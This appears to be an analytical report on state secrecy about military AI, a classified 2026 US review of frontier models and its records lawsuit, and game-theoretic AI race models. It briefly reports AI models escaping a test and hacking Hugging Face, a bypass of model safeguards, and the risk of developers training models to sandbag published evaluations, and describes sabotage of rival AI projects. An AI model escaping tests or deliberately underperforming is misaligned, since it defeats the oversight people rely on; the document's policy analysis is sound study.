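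On 2 November 2023, a few weeks into the war in Gaza, the Israeli army published a statement on its website about what it called its target factory. It said that Gospel extracted intelligence automatically to produce targets quickly, and that the software's recommendation was meant to match an analyst's own identification. At the end of the month, two Israeli news outlets, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, published a much more critical account based on interviews with intelligence officers, who said the system had helped the army bomb on a huge scale. Both accounts described Gospel as producing targets very fast, but they differed on how carefully people used those targets.

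In April 2024 the same two outlets reported on a second system, Lavender, which they said picked out people rather than buildings. The journalist Yuval Abraham had spoken to six Israeli intelligence officers. The army replied in a statement that *The Guardian* published in full.

| Subject | What the officers told Abraham | What the army replied |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | An AI system that rated how likely people were to be militants | A database for cross-referencing intelligence sources |
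| What it produced | Up to 37,000 people marked as suspected militants | Not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack |
| Human checks | Often about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was male | Analysts examine each target independently |
| Reliability | Wrong in about 10% of cases | No figure |

The army thus confirmed that something existed but denied that it did what the officers said. It also denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described doing something very similar. He said the unit started with known members of an armed group and used machine learning to find people who resembled them, and that it had used this method in the 2021 fighting.

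The denial could still be literally true. The army may have stopped using the tool he described, or it may say that only an analyst "identifies" a militant, while the software ranks candidates. A program that ranks people also needs a database, so admitting to the database does not rule out the ranking. Israeli officials have long relied on a similar ambiguity in the word "introduce" when discussing nuclear weapons.

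The lecture does not cover the officers' claims about 20-second checks or the error rate, which rest on the accounts of unnamed people whose records no outsider has seen. The army could have answered these claims with its own figures, such as how many of Lavender's suggestions its analysts rejected, but it only described the procedure analysts were supposed to follow.

### Britain and China

British officials have published principles, plans and contracts, but very little about secret uses. In February 2021 GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, issued a paper on the ethics of AI. It discussed how AI could help to trace child abusers, expose disinformation and defend against cyberattacks. Most of the paper concerned what the agency might do, and it described no particular operation. In July 2021 the Ministry of Defence announced that the army had used AI on an operation for the first time,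 but this was during an exercise in Estonia. The ministry published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in June 2022. In September 2025 the government announced a partnership with Palantir and said the partnership would speed up targeting.

Britain also firmly denies that it has fully autonomous weapons or intends to develop them. A House of Lords committee complained in December 2023 that the government had no working definition of such weapons, but the government declined to adopt one. Without a definition, nobody can say which future weapons would make the denial false.

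Chinese statements mostly concern doctrine. The State Council's AI plan of July 2017 called for AI to support military command, war games and equipment, and a 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. In 2021 China gave the United Nations a position paper on regulating military AI. In October 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress that China would speed up work on unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. None of these statements acknowledges a particular secret system, and China appears never to have officially confirmed using one in an operation.

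Purchasing notices have provided more detail. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 343 AI contracts in records the Chinese military published in 2020. Scientists at Chinese military institutes also publish research, and in 2024 a group that included some of them described adapting Llama, an open model from the American company Meta, to handle military questions. These scientists do not speak for the defence ministry, and outsiders do not know whether any unit used the adapted model.

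This record is thin partly because few foreign journalists can interview Chinese officers, and a Chinese employee who leaked information would face severe punishment. Outsiders therefore know much more about American and Israeli mistakes than Chinese ones, but they can infer little from that about who makes more of them.

### What comes out first, and from whom

The 2026 record suggests that governments announce suppliers more readily than they discuss operations, and that companies and their staff often speak before officials do. The older cases do not fit either pattern neatly.

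| Case | Supplier | Use in operations | First public source for the disputed or sensitive fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Pentagon withheld Google's name in 2018 | Confirmed for strikes in 2024 | Google staff |
| Sentient | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Redacted official records |
| Replicator | Some disclosed from 2024 | Not disclosed | Pentagon |
| Claude | Confirmed | Only "AI tools" confirmed for Iran; nothing for Venezuela | Unnamed sources |
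| May 2026 agreements | Confirmed | Not disclosed | Pentagon, after leaks about Google |
| Mythos Preview at the NSA | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Unnamed sources |
| Gospel | Army system | Confirmed | Army |
| Lavender | Army system | Army denied the reported function | Intelligence officers |

Claude and the May agreements fit the first pattern well. Maven in 2018 is the opposite case, because officials described what the project did for the war against Islamic State but refused to name its contractors. Gospel does not fit either, since the army publicised its use during a war. Officials seem willing to discuss an operation when they think it makes the military look effective or careful, and they usually mention only a category such as "AI tools". Moore's comments on the 2024 strikes are the main exception. Governments also publish rules more readily than results. The White House's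 *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) is public, but the capability threshold it relies on is classified.

The second pattern is weaker. Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024 that they would offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies, well before the Pentagon announced its contract with Anthropic. In May 2025 Microsoft acknowledged supplying AI services to Israel's defence ministry after journalists had reported on them. But Oracle (2026) issued its statement on the same day as the Pentagon's and in almost the same words, so the two had evidently coordinated. Google tried to keep its part in Maven quiet until its employees objected. The sources for the reports on Venezuela and Lavender, and for Axios's report on the NSA, were unnamed, and only Lavender's are known to have been military officers.

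Officials cannot fully control what a company reveals about a defence contract, as in the Apple case. The company may want investors and customers to know about the contract, or it may fear how its own staff would react. A government that trained a model with its own researchers and computers would have fewer outsiders to worry about, and the public might then learn little, as with Sentient. Even there, the office had to ask outsiders for ideas in 2010, and that request put the programme's name on record.

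## The classified US review of frontier AI models

In June 2026 the US government announced that it would examine the most capable commercial AI models before their release. President Trump set up the review in Executive Order 14409. The order is public, but officials have kept the tests secret and refused to publish the rules they wrote for companies.

The review covers models that companies build, so it is only a partial guide to a secret programme in which a government builds its own. It can show how officials behave when they have confirmed that something exists but want to withhold the rest, and what a records lawsuit can make them release. But officials could hardly have hidden this review, because it depends on companies that talk to reporters and later sell the models. It also can't show how a rival would react to news of a government model. China has less to fear from a check on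 American products than from such a model, although early access to those products might help American hackers as well as defenders.

### What the order requires

Trump signed the order on 2 June and gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to complete two tasks. The first is to develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of what AI models can do in cyberspace. A model that scores above a set threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting other officials, but the wording leaves it somewhat unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) assumes that the director does both.

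The second task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer can then help officials choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who also get the model early. The 30 days come before the release to these partners, so the government may see a model well over a month before the public does.

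The order describes only the benchmarking as "classified". The clause creating the framework requires officials to protect developers' confidential information and intellectual property, but it neither requires nor forbids them to classify the framework itself.

Another clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing, so a developer may decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could miss important models if a major company declined. It also points out that secrecy about government testing predates the order. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to give a federal standards agency access to their major models, under agreements that did not provide for public reporting either.

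The European Union also claims a right to examine advanced models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts the EU's AI Office, which can require access under a published law, with the American system, whose threshold is one "that no one outside can see".

### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order and well before the framework existed, his administration used a different power to control access to two models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an export control directive ordering it to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier.

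The letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way around the models' safeguards. It disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

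A later court filing by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), states that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to a model. The department soon let some organisations use Mythos 5 again, but nobody published their names. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. At about the same time, OpenAI agreed to limit its new models to government-vetted partners, as the government had requested without issuing a public order.

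The clause against licensing did not prevent any of this, because it limits only what officials can claim to do under that part of the order. A company deciding whether to join the voluntary framework would know that the government had just forced a competitor to withdraw its best products within hours. RUSI adds that a company the government has already labelled a supply chain risk, as the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic, has little leverage to refuse.

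### Finished but unpublished

On 3 August an administration official confirmed that the framework was complete, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) explained in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds were classified, and that the White House would not publish the framework even though it was unclassified. Officials would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

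Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already read a draft in late July and sent back edits, according to Fortune (2026), which cited Politico. A White House official said the administration was dealing with "many more" companies. Axios reported on 4 August that the framework would exclude open models, which anyone can download and run.

TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes an unnamed White House spokesperson on why the government would not publish an unclassified document. The spokesperson said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This accurately described government practice, since agencies hold vast numbers of unclassified papers that they never publish. People can usually request them under the Freedom of Information Act.

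Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to senior officials on 3 August. According to CyberScoop, they thought the administration had gone too far with Anthropic in June and had been too passive in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They asked which agencies decided that a model was a security risk and what standards officials used. They also wanted Congress to put the review into law.

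The Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) published the letter, which gave officials 30 days to send an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary. Warner is the vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee and can receive classified briefings. A private answer might have informed him, but it would not have helped a company plan a release. On 10 September, after the senators' deadline had passed, CBS News reported that the White House had still not indicated when it might publish the framework.

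By then OpenAI had said more than the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or say who took part, so companies can choose to publicise only the reviews that go well.

### The lawsuit and the index

On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the review. It did not ask for the tests or the threshold. It also asked similar questions about GOLD EAGLE, a software-flaw clearinghouse that the government had launched in July with a two-page press release.

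*Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) states that the Commerce and Treasury departments had not acknowledged the requests by 1 September. The White House science office had objected that the request was in an attachment. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. In March, that office had proposed its first rules for handling such requests in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026), which affirmed its commitment to "the fullest possible disclosure".

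Protect Democracy sued all four agencies on 1 September. It wanted them to finish searching by 15 September and hand over the records by the end of the month, with an index justifying anything they withheld. Its lawyers argued that a later victory would be much less useful, because new models were already going through the review. Congress was also about to decide whether to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats and on which GOLD EAGLE depends.

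The two sides reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied by letter for all four agencies. The agencies had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the letter. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal.

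| Records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | Classified; protected by the 2015 act; privileged |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Privileged |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | Classified; protected by the 2015 act; confidential business information |

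The agencies did not refuse to confirm or deny that they had records, so the legal test for official acknowledgement did not decide the outcome. Their index made public the framework's title, date and length. It also showed that by 25 June officials were telling companies which partners they had cleared. This was five weeks before the framework was finished, while the controls on Mythos 5 were still in force. Officials were still doing so in mid-September.

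The entry on legal authority is more puzzling. The agencies cited only a draft of the executive order, written nine days before Trump signed the final version. The draft includes discussion with the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. But a president can't create new legal powers by signing an order. The agencies may have thought that a voluntary scheme needed no special authority, or a fuller legal opinion may exist in an office that Protect Democracy did not ask. The index also lists no document described as the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

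These claims are the government's arguments for secrecy. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on them when it published its account on 6 November.

### Unclassified in August, classified in October

The government now claims that the framework is exempt from release because it is classified. That exemption applies only to properly classified information, yet in August the White House reportedly acknowledged that the framework was not classified.

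Both positions could have been true when officials took them, if someone classified the framework in between. The 2009 order on classification lets an agency classify a document after a member of the public has requested it, as long as the government has never officially released the information. A senior official must direct the decision for each document. The timing would look bad, but it would not make the classification illegal.

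Alternatively, only some passages may be classified, such as any that describe the threshold. The agencies would then normally have to release the rest, but they told Protect Democracy that they could not separate any part of it. The August account may also have been wrong. A judge could find out by asking who classified the framework, when, and at what level. According to Bot Mutiny, the letter claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. This wording falls between the official standards for Secret ("serious") and Top Secret ("exceptionally grave"), though it may be careless drafting.

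The August remarks alone don't help Protect Democracy much, because they disclosed the framework's status but none of its contents. The July draft may help more. If company staff without clearances read and edited nearly the same text a few days before it was finished, the government would have trouble explaining why the framework was too dangerous to release in October.

The draft could also weaken the government's claim of privilege for papers that officials exchange within the government. In 2001 the Supreme Court would not let the Interior Department use the exemption for such papers to cover documents it had exchanged with Native American tribes, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests. AI companies negotiating the rules for their own products seem to be in a similar position. But the government needs to succeed on only one of its three grounds. It has also claimed a separate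 privilege for presidential communications, and judges tend to defer to officials on national security.

### The case for secrecy

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret, and the argument is strongest for the tests. If the government published the attacks it asks models to attempt, hostile hackers would learn which ones it takes seriously and, more usefully to them, which it has overlooked. A developer that wanted to avoid the review could also train a model to do badly on the published tasks while keeping it just as capable at others.

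Developers have less reason to cheat than it first appears, because the review is voluntary and a company can avoid it by not submitting its model. But after June a company might have a reason to cheat, in the hope that an official finding that its model was not covered would protect it from a sudden order like the one Anthropic received.

Keeping the threshold secret may not stop a determined company from finding it. Suppose the threshold could lie at any of 100 points on a scale, and a company could place its own models on that scale. If it submitted different versions and learned only whether each was covered, it could locate the threshold with seven answers, because each would halve the remaining range. Officials could refuse to answer so many requests, but a large company with many models would still learn more this way than a small one with a single product.

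The government also has a reason to hide the names of the trusted partners. It says it derived them from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. Thieves could use a published list to learn which organisations had early copies of, or access to, the most capable models. These concerns would not justify hiding how officials choose the partners.

A Semafor columnist excuses the secrecy on different grounds, arguing that the government isn't hiding much because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". The columnist says researchers still don't fully understand how language models work, companies know more about AI safety than officials do, and nobody can truly certify a model as safe. On this view, the review mainly gives the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. The columnist compares AI to the aircraft of the 1920s, which took decades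 of accidents, research and regulation to become safe.

The index is consistent with this argument, since seven pages is short for a complete system of review. But the framework's length can't show how good the tests are. If there is little to hide, the claim of grave damage is also harder to believe. The government might still have a reason for silence, because a rival would benefit from learning that American testing was crude. Voters would benefit too, because they might otherwise assume that the NSA had found a model safe.

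### The case for publishing the rules

Companies that haven't read the framework can't plan for it, because they may not know whether their next model will cross the threshold, how long the review will take, or what happens if officials find a problem. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the uncertainty is worst for small companies, which lack the security staff and government contacts of the largest ones. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that big companies received. These developers may have less to lose for now because the framework reportedly excludes open models, but they can't check whether it does.

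Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and RUSI suggests that trusted-partner status may be commercially valuable. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written for Protect Democracy, argues that the administration has already played companies off against one another and retaliated against an AI company. None of this proves that officials have favoured anyone in the review. But if they approved one company's partners in a day and another's in a month, outsiders would not know, and the company that waited longer might be afraid to complain.

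The senators were more concerned about customers abroad. According to MeriTalk, they warned that foreign governments and companies might "hedge by adopting Chinese or other foreign models" if a secret process could cut off American ones without notice. The unpublished framework is only part of the cause of this real risk. Foreign users lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because of an export control directive, and the government could issue another even if it published the whole framework. Some countries were also building alternatives before then. RUSI mentions Latam-GPT, a Latin American model that Chile's president announced in February. Publishing the rules might reassure customers about routine reviews, but only a limit on the government's power to intervene would protect them from losing access again in the same way.

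Public tests might also be better. A federal office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reportedly carries out the evaluations. Its founding director, Jake Taylor, called in August for public, standardised testing tools. According to El-Mallawany, Taylor thought trusted and independent standards were worth the risk of disclosure. Outside researchers can find mistakes in a published test that could last for years in a secret one. His argument is more persuasive for general methods than for the exact questions, which lose their value once developers can train on them.

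The administration has published this kind of information elsewhere. In September it signed a separate voluntary accord with six technology companies about their internal safety controls. On 3 December the White House announced several deadlines under the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, and outsiders can check whether they do. The accord was easier to publish because it involves no secret tests, but the administration could also publish a timetable for reviewing models or a procedure for choosing partners without revealing any test questions.

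## Would acknowledging a frontier AI programme slow a race or speed it up?

No government appears to have confirmed that it is building its own frontier AI model, so there is no direct evidence of how a rival would react. Officials have to rely on mathematical models of races, the history of earlier weapons, and the first talks between the United States and China about AI.

### Why acknowledgement might calm a rival

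The case for acknowledgement rests on the premise that governments assume the worst about what they can't see. American scientists hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because they did not know how far Germany had got. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, quote Albert Einstein as writing that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb". *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that another government can see a precaution as aggression and deliberate vagueness as deceit.

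But governments also underestimate programmes they can't see. Before October 1957, American officials knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but thought it was further behind than it was. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite little priority, and poor information kept that race slow.

The argument also assumes that a government will hurry and take more risks if it fears it is behind. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States built its own as fast as it could. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. A government that is sure it can't catch up may decide not to race. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Argentina and Brazil could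 have built nuclear weapons but stayed out of the race because everyone could see how far ahead the nuclear powers were. Both countries also had other reasons, including better relations with each other.

Finally, the argument depends on a rival guessing that a programme is less threatening once the government has confirmed it and stated some limits. The government might say, for example, that it is training models for cyber defence and will not let them control weapons. The rival will probably believe that the programme exists, because governments seldom invent programmes that alarm their enemies. It has much less reason to believe the limits, since a government with aggressive plans would announce the same ones. Unless the rival can check the limits, the announcement could convince it that the programme exists without making it any less afraid.

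### Why it might make a rival hurry

Opponents of acknowledgement assume that the rival is still unsure whether the programme exists or how serious it is. That may be wrong if the rival has already found out through spies and satellites.

Even then, an official confirmation could matter, because officials in a rival country who want their own crash programme can cite it in public. They would find it much harder to win a budget debate with a secret intelligence estimate that their opponents can dispute. Confirmation would also help officials who prefer an agreement, because their government could openly propose limits on a programme that the other side had admitted. The Soviet Union did not react badly when Carter acknowledged American spy satellites in 1978, but it had satellites of its own, and a frontier AI programme might look much more threatening.

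The last premise is that a rival will speed up if it is sure it is in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and had a higher immediate payoff, but the player who chose it accumulated risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. The players' early choices, their opponents' behaviour and the fear of falling behind all pushed them towards unsafe development. However, every player was in a race from the start, so the experiment can't show what happens when someone first learns of an opponent.

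The rival may also have reasons to hold back. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind does not use a risky technology until it catches up, provided it is only moderately hostile or not very capable.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when one state races to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, its opponents become more likely to race too. Keeping the programme secret would prevent that reaction only until it was discovered, so the argument is a reason not to race, rather than a reason to race in secret. Historical comparisons are also misleading. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that racing encourages secrecy, so the fact that a race was both secret and dangerous doesn't show that secrecy caused the danger.

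### A model in which knowledge is dangerous

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), assumes that safety slows a team down. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

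A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* at 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* at 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means skill usually decides the race, so teams gain less by neglecting safety.

Suppose two teams have full enmity and each knows the other's capability. The leader's capability is 0.8 and the laggard's is 0.5. If the leader chose full safety, its score would be −0.2 (0.8 minus 1), and the laggard could win by choosing a safety of 0.69, for a score of −0.19. The leader would have to lower its own safety to get ahead again, the laggard would respond, and so on until the leader's safety fell to 0.3, the size of its lead. The laggard could then draw level only by giving up all safety, and winning with no safety would mean certain disaster, which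 is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore wins with a safety of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

The same reasoning works for any lead, *Δ*, and any enmity, *e*. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the laggard gets (1 − *e*)*s*. If the laggard overtakes, it gets almost *s* − *Δ*. The laggard stops trying to overtake when these payoffs are equal, at *s* = *Δ*/*e*. Armstrong and colleagues give this rule, with full safety whenever the lead is at least as large as the enmity. If enmity were 0.5, a lead of 0.3 would let the leader keep a safety of 0.6, and the risk would fall to 40%.

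The model has three information conditions. Teams may know nobody's capability, including their own. They may know only their own, which is the private condition, or they may know everyone's, which is the public condition. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these average risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability, *µ* | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Both capabilities known |
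|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams that know neither their own capability nor their opponent's are the most careful, because each is as likely to be ahead as behind. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the largest risks, but a weak team can win only if its opponent is weak too. When teams know both capabilities, even two strong teams will take large risks if they are close in capability. This is why more knowledge raises the risk in the table's second and third rows.

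The last row shows that this result depends on the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0.5, the race is safer if the teams know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share information in some cases and keep it secret in others, and they warn that secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement needs.

### What happens when luck matters

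In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax that assumption by adding a variable called decisiveness, *m*. A state with score *k*₁ beats a state with score *k*₂ with probability exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)), where exp is the exponential function. For example, if the first state's score is 0.3 higher, its chance of winning is about 57% when *m* is 1 and 95% when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the earlier rule of *Δ*/*e*, where *e* is enmity.

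Openness about capabilities is safer when luck plays a larger part in who wins. A state that can't be sure of winning by neglecting safety has less reason to neglect it, even when it knows its rival is close. States that discover a large gap between them also compete less. In one simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge until decisiveness (how little the outcome depends on luck) reached about 6, and more dangerous above that.

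It is hard to say how decisive an AI race would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness is low when researchers must search through many ideas for one that works, and high when they are improving an existing technology. A programme that mainly trained larger versions of known models would therefore be in a more decisive race than one looking for a new method, and it would run a greater risk by revealing a narrow lead. Decisiveness can also rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when they would have a weapon, and they greatly increased spending.

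Another assumption is that the losing team can't cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues assumed instead that the loser's tests also add to the danger, states in the model took less care, because each bore the whole burden of its own safety measures but shared the benefit with its rival. This version is closer to real AI research, in which a team that never wins can still lose control of a model.

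In both models, each state chooses its level of safety once. The most important change may be to let states respond to each other over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster, and finds that hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. A firm may be willing to go slowly while it can see its competitor doing the same. If it can't see, it has to worry that the competitor is rushing ahead. Knowing a competitor's capabilities can therefore be necessary for a lasting agreement, even if that knowledge is dangerous in a single contest.

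### Knowing that a programme exists

The teams in these models already know that they have rivals, so the results are not directly about acknowledgement. The models compare what happens when teams know more or less about capability. A government that confirms only that it has a frontier AI programme doesn't reveal how capable its AI is, so the confirmation doesn't create the condition in which both sides' capabilities are known.

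The Cold War cases support this distinction, because in both, Washington reacted to evidence or claims about Soviet capability long after it knew that the programme existed. It knew about the Soviet satellite programme before 1957, but sped up its own only after the Soviet Union showed what it could do by launching Sputnik. Each side also knew that the other was building long-range missiles, but Khrushchev's exaggerated account of how many he had alarmed Washington.

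Emery-Xu and colleagues use South Africa as a case where secrecy prevented a race. The country assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. Other governments suspected a weapons programme, and the United States stopped selling it nuclear fuel, but they did not know how far the programme had progressed, and no neighbour built a bomb in response. This is fairly weak evidence that secrecy prevents races, since no other country in the region was close to building a bomb.

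In a small extension of the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, merely confirming a programme could matter if the leading state isn't sure that its rival has one. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader knows it would be 0.3 ahead of its rival and that enmity is again full. If the leader thinks there is a 50% chance that it has no rival, it can expect to get at least 0.5 by keeping full safety. It would therefore never cut its safety below 0.5, since even certain victory would then be worth less than that. If the rival confirms its programme, the leader may cut its safety to 0.3, so the largest risk of disaster it would accept rises from 50% to 70%.

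But if the leader already thought there was a 90% chance of a rival, it would have cut its safety to 0.3 before the announcement, and the confirmation would change nothing. A government should therefore worry most about confirming a programme that its rival doubts. This illustration leaves out the public reaction to an announcement, which could push the rival's leaders to act even if they learned nothing new.

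### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat each side's knowledge of the other's programmes as a way to stop the race altogether. They argue that a major power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let that rival either gain complete dominance or risk losing control of a dangerous system. Since every power can expect this, none should try for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists.

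The attacks they describe escalate in stages. A state would begin by spying on a project, then secretly spoil its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that failed, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power plant, and then missile strikes. Finally, it would threaten targets unrelated to AI. They expect the threat of such attacks to delay the most dangerous systems while governments work out how to verify that projects are safe.

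The plan needs projects to be visible. A state can't threaten a project it hasn't found, and the project's owner won't be deterred unless it believes the state could find the project. The state also has to tell a dangerous training project from a data centre that runs AI for customers, or it might attack the wrong one. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to allow inspections, and compare these to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly unarmed planes over their territory. They also suggest, more speculatively, that an AI system could inspect a site and report only whether it broke the agreed limits.

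Under such a system, if a government confirmed a programme early, rivals could make demands or take limited action before the stakes were high. If they discovered a hidden programme when it was nearly finished, they would have little time to respond and might choose a more violent attack. But saboteurs would also learn from the announcement where to look, so the government would have good reason to stay silent unless its rivals offered something in return, such as a promise not to attack a site that passed inspection.

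*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default, but says only that the consequences of breaking the rules are "hopefully" large enough to deter anyone. There is reason to doubt this, because a model becomes dangerous gradually, unlike a missile launch, which is easy to recognise, and two governments may disagree about when a model has become too dangerous. Sabotage is also a weaker punishment than nuclear retaliation, which destroys a country. It may only delay a project, especially if the project's owner has stored copies of the model elsewhere. Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, did not end Iran's nuclear programme.

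Sabotage could also start a war. A government whose data centre exploded might not know whether the attacker intended to stop there. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to reduce this danger by having states explain the escalation ladder in advance and build data centres far from cities. Explaining the ladder would help, but a state that promised never to go beyond cyberattacks would also be telling its rival how to prepare. The proposal also depends on projects staying large. If a small cluster of chips could one day train a dangerous model, a rival would have much more trouble finding the cluster.

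### What a rival would know anyway

If a government's frontier programme needs large data centres, the best place to start looking for it is the electricity supply. A site with 100,000 advanced chips, each needing 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, would draw 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. It would need a power line or its own generators, and satellites could photograph the buildings and cooling equipment during construction.

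Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites would easily spot a large government compound in the American desert. They estimate that putting the computers underground instead would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

Chips can be traced through the few companies that can make and package them. A country that makes its own chips can hide its supply better than one that has to import or smuggle them. Hiring and a sudden fall in published research are also clues to a secret programme. Spies might learn the most, because they can discover what the computers are for. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single unknown flaw in an office messaging program or a phone could be enough to spy on most AI companies. An isolated military network would be harder to enter.

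The chance of detection depends heavily on how these clues combine. Suppose that electricity use, satellite images, chip purchases, hiring and espionage each have an independent 30% chance of exposing a programme in a given year. The chance that at least one exposes it is then about 83%. If the programme rents part of a publicly known commercial data centre, electricity use and satellite images no longer reveal it, and the chance falls to about 66%. These figures are only illustrative, and real clues are not independent, since a government that is good at hiding one is probably good at hiding others.

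Finding a building is also much easier than finding out what happens inside it. Suppose one of a country's 50 large data centres houses a secret programme, and foreign analysts flag a secret site 90% of the time and an ordinary one 10% of the time. They would expect to flag about five ordinary sites, so a flagged site would have only about a 16% chance of being the secret one. A rival could therefore be sure that a country had enough computers for a frontier programme without being sure that the programme existed.

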